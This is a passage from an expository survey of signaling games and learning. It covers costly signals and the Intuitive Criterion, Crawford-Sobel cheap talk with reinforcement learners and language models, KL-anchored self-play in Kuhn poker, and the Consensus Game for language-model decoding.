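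Experiments with people give some support for partial honesty. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, found that partial communication can still occur when the signal costs too little to align the players' interests.

### Learners who ask who would send an unexpected signal

Game theorists who reason about what players should believe reach a different conclusion. In an equilibrium without diplomas, employers never see one, so nothing they observe tells them how to respond to one. If they would pay a diploma holder 1.5 or less, no worker has a reason to buy a diploma. In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the Intuitive Criterion to rule out implausible beliefs of this kind. For a signal that nobody sends in a given equilibrium:

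1. Find the types of sender who would lose by sending it even if the receiver responded in the way they like best. The receiver should assume that the signal does not come from them.
2. Check whether some remaining type would then gain by sending it, whatever the receiver believes about the remaining types. If so, discard the equilibrium.

Suppose nobody buys diplomas and everyone earns 1.5. A worker unexpectedly turns up with a diploma of level 0.8. A less able worker would net at most 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 by buying it, so the employer should conclude that this worker is able and pay her 2. An able worker then nets 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 by buying the diploma, more than 1.5, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

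The criterion also rules out the mixed equilibrium at e\* = 0.8, where less able workers earn 1 and able workers earn 1.4. A diploma of level 1.1 would bring a less able worker at most 0.9, but an able worker recognized by it would earn 1.45. Separation at 1.5 fails because a diploma of level 1.1 would identify able workers just as well at a lower cost. Only separation at e\* = 1 remains, which economists call the Riley equilibrium. In the begging game above, the criterion rules out silence if begging costs 0.3, because a healthy child would lose by begging even if the parent always responded with food.

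The Intuitive Criterion selects the honest equilibrium in games where Wagner's populations mostly don't reach it. In 2018, Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He studied whether learners could arrive at the beliefs the criterion requires. They modeled populations of patient, long-lived players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Young senders don't know how receivers respond to an unusual signal, so they try it to find out. Types that have more to gain from the signal try it more often, and receivers learn from those attempts.

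With a single level of diploma, this means employers must consider a diploma holder at least as likely to be able as the average worker, so they can't pay her less than 1.5. This wage floor is too low to eliminate pooling, because an able worker who pays for a diploma and still gets 1.5 loses money.

In 2020, Fudenberg and He added the assumption that players know each other's payoffs. Workers then know that no employer will pay more than 2. A less able worker who has learned that she earns 1.5 without a diploma has no reason to try one of level 0.8, but an able worker does. Employers therefore see such diplomas mostly from able workers. Fudenberg and He prove that every outcome these learners can settle on, in the limit of long lives and great patience, satisfies the Intuitive Criterion. In a version of Spence's game with finely spaced diplomas and wages, the only outcome that satisfies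 it is roughly the Riley equilibrium.

The two approaches differ over who buys a diploma when nobody is expected to. Wagner's reduced game omits the policy of paying 2 with a diploma and 1.5 without. As long as nobody buys diplomas, an employer with this policy does exactly as well as one who pays a flat wage, so the policy can become common by drift, as unused responses can in Lewis games. If e\* = 0.8 and more than 80% of employers adopt it, able workers start buying diplomas and less able workers do not. Whether the policy becomes that common depends on who buys the few diplomas that appear before then. If able and less able workers buy them by mistake equally often, an employer who pays 2 loses 0.5 on each on average, compared with 0.25 at a wage of 1.5, and the policy dies out. If only able workers try them out, it spreads. Deliberate experiments thus reveal the sender's type, while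 random mistakes may not. Wagner's finding that pooling is strictly stable depends partly on leaving this policy out, and Fudenberg and He's result depends on players who know a lot and plan far ahead.

### What depends on the learning rule

Under every rule studied, learners who reach an honest equilibrium tend to reach the one with the least costly signal. Suppose employers insist on a diploma of level 1.9, although level 1.1 would be enough to keep less able workers away. An employer who accepts the lower diploma loses nothing, because only able workers would get either. Once more than 60% of employers accept it, able workers gain by switching. Under the best-response dynamics, a single able worker with the lower diploma makes accepting it the better policy, so the higher requirement is unstable. Under the replicator dynamics, populations can get stuck at the higher diploma, but Wagner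 found that more starting points lead to the lower one.

Learning rules differ in whether they lead to honesty. In Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson's 1997 model, employers and workers revise their beliefs and choices in discrete steps, with occasional small disturbances. According to Wagner's summary, the market can end at the Riley equilibrium, at pooling, or in a cycle in which able workers always buy the diploma and less able workers buy it every other period. The cycle corresponds to the mixed equilibrium. Hans Jørgen Jacobsen and colleagues used Peyton Young's model, in which players sample past play and sometimes make mistakes. Whenever honest equilibria exist, that process spends almost all its time at the Riley equilibrium in the long run.

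This need not contradict Wagner, who measured basins of attraction rather than stochastic stability. Small populations behave differently. Huttegger and colleagues studied a game that resembles the begging game but has free signals and no honest equilibrium. They report that a small population with rare mutation spends 57% of its time communicating perfectly, and that this share falls as the population grows.

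There are far fewer results for reinforcement learning. Huttegger and colleagues' results for Roth-Erev learners all concern Lewis games, and in 2014 they knew of none for games with costly signals or conflicting interests. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. Each pair played 500 rounds, and each setting had 1,000 runs. The child could stay silent or send a weak or a strong signal.

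| Setting | Child's most common strategy | Parent's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Parent should keep the food | never beg, 83.3% of runs | always keep, 97.1% |
| Parent should give the food | never beg, 46.1% | always give, 94.6% |
| Parent should give, by a smaller margin | never beg, 82.4% | always give, 48.2% |

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signaling, but their evidence doesn't support this. They compare begging with silence while holding the parent's action fixed, but a signal is only worth sending if it changes what the parent does. In their simulations, the child was also either needy in every round or healthy in every round, so the parent had nothing to learn from a signal. The results show that learners drop a costly signal that carries no information. They did not test whether Q-learners would find an honest or partly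 honest convention when need varies from round to round.

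## Cheap talk with a biased sender

Messages that can't be checked can carry information even when sender and receiver disagree, as long as they do not disagree too much. Suppose a department knows how much money it needs, somewhere between 0 and 1 million, and a finance office decides how much to grant. The office wants to grant exactly what the department needs, while the department always wants 50,000 more than that. The department can claim any amount without penalty, and the office can't check the claim. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender in this position can credibly communicate the true value only roughly.

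### Why credible messages are vague

In the standard version of the Crawford-Sobel game, the state θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The sender observes θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an act a. The receiver earns −(a − θ)² and the sender earns −(a − θ − b)², so the sender wants the act to be b above θ. The sender's bias b is 0.05 for the department. The receiver's best act is the average of the states in which the sender uses the message.

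Exact reports don't last, because if the office took every claim at face value, a department that needs 0.30 would ask for 0.35. The office would learn to subtract 0.05, the department would then ask for 0.40, and so on.

Vague reports can last because a sender who wants to exaggerate can only do so by a lot. Suppose the department says "low" if it needs less than 0.4 and "high" otherwise, so the office grants 0.2 after "low" and 0.7 after "high". A department that needs 0.3 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so it says "low". A department that needs 0.4 wants 0.45, which is halfway between the two grants, so it doesn't care which message it sends.

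Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the range into intervals in this way. At each cut point, the act that the sender wants must lie halfway between the acts for the two neighboring intervals. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which must be positive, so N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. With b = 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three are possible:

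| Intervals | Cut points | Acts | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Exact reports (not an equilibrium) | | | 0 | 0.0025 |

Both players do better on average in equilibria with more intervals. An equilibrium can have at most seven intervals at a bias of 0.01 and at most two at 0.12. Babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is 0.25 or more.

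Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, and the Intuitive Criterion from the previous section can't rule it out. The criterion depends on who would send an unexpected signal, but in cheap talk a babbling sender can use all the messages at random, so the receiver never gets an unexpected one. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that the standard refinements therefore can't select among equilibria in these games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that if trained agents ignore a communication channel, they may have converged to the wrong equilibrium, and neither a better optimizer nor a larger channel will fix that.

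### Two learners without memory

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated two reinforcement learners in a version of the game with six states: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The sender has six messages and the receiver has eleven acts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Neither learner's choices depend on earlier rounds, so the receiver can't punish a lie later. Condorelli and Furlan chose this setup to represent a large population whose members meet anonymously.

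The sender keeps an estimate of the value of each message in each state, and the receiver keeps an estimate of the value of each act after each message. The estimates start at random values. In each round:

1. The computer draws a state, the sender chooses a message and the receiver chooses an act. Both use the softmax rule, which picks an option with estimate Q with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). The number τ is the temperature.
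2. Each learner gets its payoff r and changes the estimate for the option it used from Q to Q + 0.1 × (r − Q). All other estimates stay the same.
3. The temperature falls a little. In round t it is 0.1 × e^(−0.000005(t − 1)).

For example, suppose the bias is 0.1, the state is 0.4 and the receiver chooses 0.6. The sender earns −(0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1)² = −0.01. If its estimate for that message was −0.05, the new estimate is −0.046.

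The falling temperature makes the learners experiment at first and later choose mostly the options they estimate to be best. Given two options with estimates of −0.01 and −0.05, a learner picks the one with the higher estimate 60% of the time at the start and 99% of the time after 500,000 rounds.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. A run stopped when both learners' choice probabilities had changed by less than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds in a row, or after 10 million rounds. Most runs took fewer than a million rounds. Because learners' behavior can stabilize without reaching an equilibrium, Condorelli and Furlan also measured how often each learner chose something other than a best reply, and how much it could have gained by replying optimally.

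Every run met the stopping rule, and most ended at a Nash equilibrium. The exceptions were concentrated around the bias where exact reports stop being an equilibrium and the bias where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, a learner could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply.

### Why learners drop to the second-best equilibrium

With six states, exact reports are an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because the states are 0.2 apart and a lie would overshoot what the sender wants. Above 0.1, only a few divisions of the states are possible. The payoffs imply the following (a slash separates groups of states that share a message, and the numbers in brackets are the receiver's average loss):

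| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Second most informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 (0.017) | 0, 0.2 / the rest (0.037) |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0, 0.2 / the rest (0.037) | 0 / the rest (0.067) |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 / the rest (0.067) | babbling (0.117) |
| above 0.3 | babbling (0.117) | none |

When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. As the bias rose, they switched to the second while the first still existed. Above 0.3 they babbled, because babbling is the only equilibrium there.

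Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the drop happens when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two equilibria. This can't be true of the sender's average payoff. In any equilibrium the sender's average loss is the receiver's loss plus b², so the gap between the first two equilibria in the table is 0.02 at every bias. However, the sender's preference between two messages in a particular state does shrink.

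In the three-way division in the first row, a sender in state 0 can send its own message and get act 0, or send the middle message and get act 0.3. Its loss is b² with the first message and (0.3 − b)² with the second, where b is the bias. Its own message is better by 0.024 at a bias of 0.11, but by only 0.006 at 0.14. Once the temperature has fallen to 0.01, a sender choosing between these two messages picks the middle one 8% of the time at the lower bias and 35% at the higher one.

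At a bias of 0.14, these errors can unravel the division:

1. With state 0 mixed in, the average state behind the middle message falls from 0.3 to about 0.26, and the receiver becomes almost as likely to choose 0.2 as 0.3.
2. The sender in state 0 wants 0.14. An even mix of 0.2 and 0.3 costs it 0.015, while its own message costs it 0.020, so it now prefers the middle message.
3. The sender in state 0.4 wants 0.54. The middle message now gives it acts that are too low, so it moves up to the top message.
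4. States 0 and 0.2 are left sharing one message and the other four states share another, which is the second equilibrium.

The learners fell further short when the bias was small. They reported the state exactly only when the bias was close to zero, although exact reports remain an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. At a bias of about 0.05 they were already using the three-way division. The receiver's loss of 0.017 is close to that of the three-interval equilibrium in the continuous game, so the learners did about as well as they could have if the states had been closer together. Even without a bias, other learning rules don't guarantee exact reports. Hu and colleagues proved that urn learners can end in partial pooling.

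### Changing the learners and the game

Condorelli and Furlan repeated the simulations with 25 combinations of learning rate and cooling speed. Learners that cooled more slowly, and so explored for longer, reached equilibrium more often and came closer to the most informative one. Intermediate learning rates worked best for reaching equilibrium. The pattern across biases stayed the same.

They also changed the game itself:

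| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 messages | Usually the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow |
| 9 messages | Same pattern, slower learning |
| 9 or 21 acts | Same pattern |
| 3 or 9 states | Same pattern, with more noise at nine |
| Loss grows with the fourth power of the error, or in proportion to it | Same pattern |
| Higher states more likely | Close to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver |
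| Lower states more likely | Sender did better than with babbling, receiver did worse |

Communication hurt the receiver only in the last row. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect this happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good acts. At an equilibrium, the receiver can't do worse than it would under babbling, because it could ignore the messages and always choose the same act. So either those runs did not end at exact equilibria, or the babbling benchmark includes acts that the learner didn't have.

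### Evolution and best replies

Theorists had reason to expect informative play before anyone ran these simulations. Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), in *Evolutionary Stability in Games of Communication*, call a set of outcomes entry resistant if newcomers can't displace it. They prove that in games with partial common interest, no such set contains the outcome without communication.

In the example of the department and the finance office, babbling is vulnerable to newcomers who use unused messages. Suppose everyone babbles, two messages are unused, and offices grant 0.5 after any message. Some new departments then send the first unused message when they need less than 0.4 and the second when they need more. Some new offices grant 0.2 after the first, 0.7 after the second, and 0.5 after any other message. The newcomers do as well as the old population when they meet its members, and better when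 they meet each other.

Condorelli and Furlan cite this work as showing that the most informative equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel game is the evolutionarily stable one. The entry-resistance result is weaker because it rules out silence but does not select among the informative equilibria.

Best-reply learning comes closer to that stronger claim. According to Condorelli and Furlan, Gordon and colleagues (2022) and Sémirat and Forges (2024) found that it leads to the most informative equilibrium. For example, if the bias is 0.05 and the sender starts with two messages and a cut at 0.5, the receiver replies with acts of 0.25 and 0.75. The sender is then indifferent at 0.45, so it moves the cut there. The next cuts are 0.425 and 0.4125, and the distance to the equilibrium cut of 0.4 halves every time.

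With three messages in use, the same process leads to cuts at 0.13 and 0.47. With four, the lowest interval shrinks until the sender stops using its message, which leaves three. But if the sender starts with only two, the process never adds a third. The outcome therefore depends on how many messages the sender uses at first, and exploration helps by keeping more of them in use.

### A receiver that adjusts at once

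*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) instead studies a sender that learns by a similar softmax rule but never stops experimenting, and a receiver that knows the sender's current policy and always gives the best reply to it. The motivating example is a platform such as Airbnb that advises hosts on prices, where the hosts understand how the algorithm behaves.

Babbling is unstable when the sender has no bias. If one message becomes slightly more common in state 0.8, the receiver's act after that message rises slightly. This makes the message more attractive in high states and less attractive in low ones, so it becomes more informative. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 states, any policy the sender settles on gives the players at least 98% of what they could gain from exact reports. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the share was between 98.0% and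 99.5%. These learners do much better than urn learners stuck in partial pooling, partly because a slightly wrong act loses little payoff in this game, while every wrong act in a Lewis game earns zero.

Exploration also keeps the sender from reporting exactly. If 20% of messages are random, the receiver moves its act toward 0.5 after every message. The message for state 0.1 then leads to an act of 0.18, and the message for state 0 leads to 0.1. A sender in state 0.1 does better by sending the message for state 0, so states near the ends of the range begin to share messages. In most simulations, very slow cooling eventually removed this pooling.

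With a bias, the learning process has no stable outcome. Calvano and colleagues prove that if b is greater than 0.025 (for 21 states), the probability that the sender settles near any equilibrium of the game is zero when the final temperature and exploration rate are small enough. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or a few messages, and below them the language kept changing:

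1. The sender in each lower state learns to use the message of a higher state, because it wants a higher act.
2. The message that the lowest state used to send is now sent only at random, so the receiver replies to it with an act close to 0.5.
3. Senders in states near the middle find that this suits them and start using that message, and the cycle continues.

This language is unstable, but the receiver knows what the messages mean at any given moment, so they carry a lot of information. The sender and receiver both earned more than they would in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium. The bound on the number of intervals applies to equilibria, and learners that never reach one can exceed it, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the bound "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed".

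Condorelli and Furlan's learners did settle, perhaps because their exploration fades to zero and their receiver can only choose acts in steps of 0.1, so small changes in what a message means don't change the best act. Their receiver also learns no faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling, but they did not test this. Slower cooling brought Condorelli and Furlan's learners closer to the best equilibrium, but it lowered the payoff of Calvano and colleagues' biased sender.

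### Neural networks with conflicting interests

Early experiments with neural networks suggested that agents communicate only if they cooperate. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own valuation of the items. The agents took turns making proposals, and either could accept the other's latest one. In some conditions they could also exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Self-interested agents were rewarded for their own share, and prosocial agents for the total value of both shares. The table gives the total value as a fraction of the maximum, averaged over 20 training runs:

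| | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In Cao and colleagues' negotiation experiments, self-interested agents gained nothing from exchanging symbols and mostly sent the same one over and over. They did better when they could see each other's proposals, which are binding if accepted. Cao and colleagues write that this agrees with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender with a bias of 0.05 can still distinguish three intervals. The negotiators may also have had informative equilibria available but ended up at a babbling one.

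In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) dispute the conclusion that communication requires full cooperation. They trained neural networks on a version of the Crawford-Sobel game in which the states lie on a circle, and varied how far the interests of sender and receiver conflicted. With standard learning algorithms, the agents communicated even when their interests partly conflicted, and communicated more when their interests were closer. Condorelli and Furlan point out that nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circular game, so it isn't clear how close the agents came to the best one.

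### People and language models reveal more than equilibrium allows

People in Crawford-Sobel experiments reveal less as the sender's bias grows, which the theory predicts, but they often reveal more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. Cai and Wang found both patterns in 2006. Condorelli and Furlan acknowledge that their learners don't fit the human data well, because they reveal no more than they would in that equilibrium.

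People don't reliably reach an equilibrium either. In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues had people play sender-receiver games under four sets of incentives. Some games used messages with established meanings and others used meaningless ones. Players learned to communicate, but they sometimes changed the established meanings, and some receivers believed messages that they shouldn't have. Blume and colleagues compared several criteria for predicting which equilibrium players would reach, including one that selects the equilibrium with the highest average payoffs, but none was reliable in all the games.

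Language models reveal even more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models as senders, with the state, the bias and the payoff rule in the prompt and no training in the game. It measures how much of the uncertainty about the state each message removed, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a bias of 0.01 the average was 0.96, compared with 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. At 0.12 it was 0.82, compared with 0.18. These averages exclude one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which often gave unusable answers.

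The models typically reported the state plus their bias, so a sender with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 wrote 0.62. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. This usually lowered the sender's payoff.

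The sender lost by being vague because of how the experiment modeled the receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical procedure that learned what each model's messages meant, so it subtracted the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a revealing sender with a bias b of 0.12 loses b², or 0.014, while a sender who follows the two-interval equilibrium loses 0.050. The experiment gave the models no chance to learn from the receiver's replies. A sender trained against a receiver that subtracts 0.12 would gain by exaggerating by 0.24 instead, until the receiver adjusted.

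## Self-play anchored to a reference policy

Most of the learners discussed so far started at random, so chance events early in learning and basins of attraction determined which equilibrium they reached. A penalty for departing from a reference policy can also determine the equilibrium. This effect is easiest to see in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, as when two debaters compete for a verdict.

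### Equilibria of equal value

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so payoff dominance can't be used to choose between them. To see why the values are equal, let u be the first player's payoff, and let (s, t) and (s′, t′) be equilibria. Then u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t), because the first player can't gain by switching from s to s′, and u(s′, t) ≥ u(s′, t′), because the second player can't gain by switching from t′ to t. So u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t′), and swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality. Players who follow different equilibria also lose nothing by it, since (s′, t) is an equilibrium too, whereas players who follow opposite conventions in a Lewis game always fail.

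Kuhn poker is a small example. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player bets another chip or checks. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibria. They differ only in how often the first player bluffs by betting with the jack, a probability α that can be anything from 0 to 1/3:

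- With the jack, the first player bets with probability α and never calls a bet.
- With the queen, she checks, and calls a bet with probability 1/3 + α.
- With the king, she bets with probability 3α and always calls.
- The second player always bets or calls with the king. He calls with the queen one time in three, and after a check he bluffs with the jack one time in three.

If the first player holds the jack, she loses one chip by checking. If she bets, she loses two chips against a king and breaks even on average against a queen, where she is called and loses two chips one time in three and wins one chip otherwise. Betting therefore also loses one chip on average, so she has no reason to prefer either. She must bet with the king three times as often as with the jack, because if she bluffed more than that, the second player would gain by always calling with the queen.

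The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average whatever α is, but the equilibria differ in how much her opening move reveals. At α = 0 she always checks, which is total pooling. At α = 1/3 a check shows she doesn't have the king, and when she bets, she has it three times out of four.

### How the reference chooses

Let σ(a) be the probability that a policy takes action a, and ρ(a) the probability under the reference. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

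KL(σ‖ρ) = Σ_a σ(a) log(σ(a)/ρ(a)).

The KL divergence KL(σ‖ρ) between a player's policy σ and the reference policy ρ is zero if the policies agree, and it becomes very large if σ often takes an action that ρ almost never takes. Each player maximizes payoff − λ × KL(σ‖ρ), where λ sets how strongly the player is pulled toward ρ.

Suppose the reference flips a fair coin at every decision in Kuhn poker. The table gives the divergence for the three decisions that depend on α:

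| α | Betting with the jack | Betting with the king | Calling with the queen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.057 | 1.443 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.459 |
| 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.215 |
| 0.3 | 0.082 | 0.368 | 0.036 | 0.486 |
| 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.806 |

The total is smallest at α = 0.201, which is also the equilibrium with the highest entropy. If the reference already played the equilibrium with α = 0.1, that equilibrium would be the nearest instead.

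A common learning rule of this kind multiplies three factors and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one:

σ_new(a) ∝ σ(a)^c × ρ(a)^(1 − c) × e^(c·h·q(a)), with c = 1/(1 + hλ),

where h is the step size and q(a) the current payoff of action a. At an equilibrium, betting and checking with the jack pay the same, so the last factor cancels and only the pull remains. With h = 1 and λ = 0.5, a player who bluffs 10% of the time moves to 19% in one step if the reference is a coin flip. Mutation works in much the same way on the pooling equilibria of a Lewis game. The term ε Σ log x_i in Hofbauer and Huttegger's formula is, up to a constant, a KL penalty for departing from an even mix of strategies, with σ and ρ in reverse order.

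If the reference stays fixed, the players generally don't reach a Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed uniform reference, they reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, avoids this by resetting the reference to the current policy at regular intervals.

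*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compares this method with others on 180 random zero-sum games with exactly computable equilibria. Starting from a uniform reference policy, the method reached the most random equilibrium in all 162 games where both it and the poker algorithm CFR+ converged. CFR+, which averages its past play, reached a less random equilibrium in 94% of the games. In Kuhn poker, the anchored method bluffed with probability 0.180, compared with 0.068 for CFR+.

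The anchored method also slightly missed the predicted 0.201. In *The Curvature Shadow*, Leal (2026) found that a weaker pull toward the reference policy brought the result closer, to 0.189 at λ = 0.18. At λ = 0.1, the pull was too weak to stop the players from cycling.

### Requesting an equilibrium

If learners end at the equilibrium nearest to the reference, a designer can choose the equilibrium by choosing the reference. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this in Kuhn poker and four smaller games. One of these is matching pennies with an added safe option that always yields the value of the game, so in equilibrium a player can use that option with any probability and split the rest evenly between heads and tails. A sixth game has a two-dimensional set of equilibria. The work is a single-author preprint from September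 2026, and its games have 2 to 12 decision points.

Leal set the reference to one of nine equilibria in each game and ran the method with regular resets. On average, the learners ended 0.007 away from the requested probability (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.015). Their median exploitability, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best replies, was 0.00005.

This is less surprising because an equilibrium reference remains an equilibrium when the penalty applies. A player who follows it incurs no penalty and can't gain by deviating. These runs mainly show that the algorithm stays at that equilibrium or finds it.

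References that are not equilibria are a harder test of the rule. Leal mixed equilibria with the uniform policy in 75 ways, held each mixture fixed, and compared where the learners ended with the equilibrium nearest the mixture, this time weighting each decision by how often it arises. A regression of the results on the predictions gave a slope of 0.969 (confidence interval 0.950 to 0.987) and an intercept of 0.019. An exact rule would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the confidence intervals exclude both. The line is still close to the prediction, giving 0.116 where the rule predicts 0.10.

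The average deviation was 0.012. It was at most 0.005 in three of the games and 0.030 in Kuhn poker, which is 9% of the range that α can take. Kuhn poker is the only one of the five games in which a move can reveal private information, so the evidence is weakest for the game most relevant to signaling. Part of the deviation comes from the measurement, since the learners' final policies were not equilibria and so did not exactly match any member of the family. When Leal instead assigned each policy to the closest equilibrium, the average deviation fell to 0.004.

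He also tested Kuhn poker with a reference policy that differed from the starting policy. Learners that started at α = 0.05 with a reference at 0.30 ended at 0.300, and those that started at 0.30 with a reference at 0.05 ended at 0.050. Theory predicts this in a zero-sum game where each player moves once, because the penalty leaves only one equilibrium.

### Where steering fails

The results depend on the step size. At the step size that worked for Kuhn poker, learning did not converge in two of the four smaller games, where exploitability stayed between 0.18 and 0.33. In matching pennies with a safe option, the runs appeared to converge but ended at different equilibria, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a single run could have reached the predicted equilibrium by luck. All the games except Kuhn poker needed a step a quarter as large, which Leal chose using only runs with a uniform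 reference.

Learners also fall short of some equilibria near the edge of the set. In one game, where the probability could range from 0 to 1/3, a target of 0.32 led to 0.186 and a target of 0.28 led to 0.196. Both results were equilibria, so measuring exploitability would not reveal the error. In the game with two dimensions, the average error was 0.001 for 15 interior targets and 0.139 for the six targets closest to the edge.

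A fixed reference that is not an equilibrium makes the players exploitable. In Kuhn poker, exploitability fell from 0.25 to 0.085 chips as Leal weakened the pull toward the reference from 2.0 to 0.35. Even 0.085 chips is more than the game's value of 0.056 chips. At a pull of 0.25, the learners became unstable and exploitability rose again.

The experiments used exact payoffs, without the sampling noise of ordinary training. A neural network with 770 parameters matched a table's results to within 0.03, and a small attention network varied more from run to run. Nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for large models.

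### The Consensus Game

Ties between equilibria also occur when the players' interests agree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a reference policy to break such a tie in a signaling game between two uses of one language model. One use is to ask the model for the answer to a question, and the other is to show it an answer and ask whether it is correct. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) found that the two favored different answers on about 60% of the questions in four benchmarks, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA.

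The game goes as follows:

1. A coin flip selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result.
2. The generator picks one of the candidate answers.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the result of the coin flip.
4. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

This is a Lewis game with two states, two acts and one signal per candidate answer. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. Sending "Honolulu" in the correct state and "Nairobi" in the incorrect state is a signaling system, but so is the reverse.

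Jacob and colleagues break the tie with a KL penalty that pulls each player toward what the language model would have said at the start. After many rounds, their learning rule gives approximately

generator's probability of an answer ∝ initial probability × e^(Q/λ),

where Q is half the average probability with which the discriminator has guessed the coin flip correctly after that answer. The discriminator's rule has the same form. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

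Suppose the generator, asked for a correct answer, initially says "Honolulu" with probability 0.6 and "Nairobi" with probability 0.4, while the discriminator accepts them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55. The formulas take both players to about 99% for "Honolulu", because the generator initially favors it more strongly than the discriminator favors "Nairobi". If the discriminator's initial probability for "Honolulu" were 0.35, they would agree on "Nairobi" instead.

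The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent. The rescaled generator compares an answer's probability under a prompt for a correct answer with its probability under a prompt for an incorrect one. The game starts from these rescaled probabilities.

| Benchmark | Generator | Rescaled generator | Discriminator | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
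| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High (harder reading) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The game improved on both starting policies in five of the six benchmarks, although on ARC-Challenge and RACE-High the rescaling accounts for about three quarters of the gain over the plain generator. On HHH, the discriminator started out better than the generator, and the game made it worse. Weakening the generator's pull toward its starting policy to 0.01 and strengthening the discriminator's to 1.0 raised the score to 70.6, but a user would need to know in advance which of the two to trust. Gains were small on grade-school mathematics, where the game scored 23.0 and a majority vote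 scored 22.5.

Zhang and colleagues changed the game so that the players must agree on a ranking of the candidates. They prove that n candidates then give n! equilibria, or 24 for four answers, so this version also needs initial policies to select one. Their players respond to each other's latest policy instead of the average of all past ones. In one example, the players agreed within about 100 rounds, while the original method took about 3,000 and fluctuated. With the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 45.1 to 46.9 on MMLU but fell from 62.8 to 60.3 on RACE-High. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) applies the approach to questions about medical images and calls it collusion when the two players reinforce a wrong answer.

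### Starting from a pretrained model

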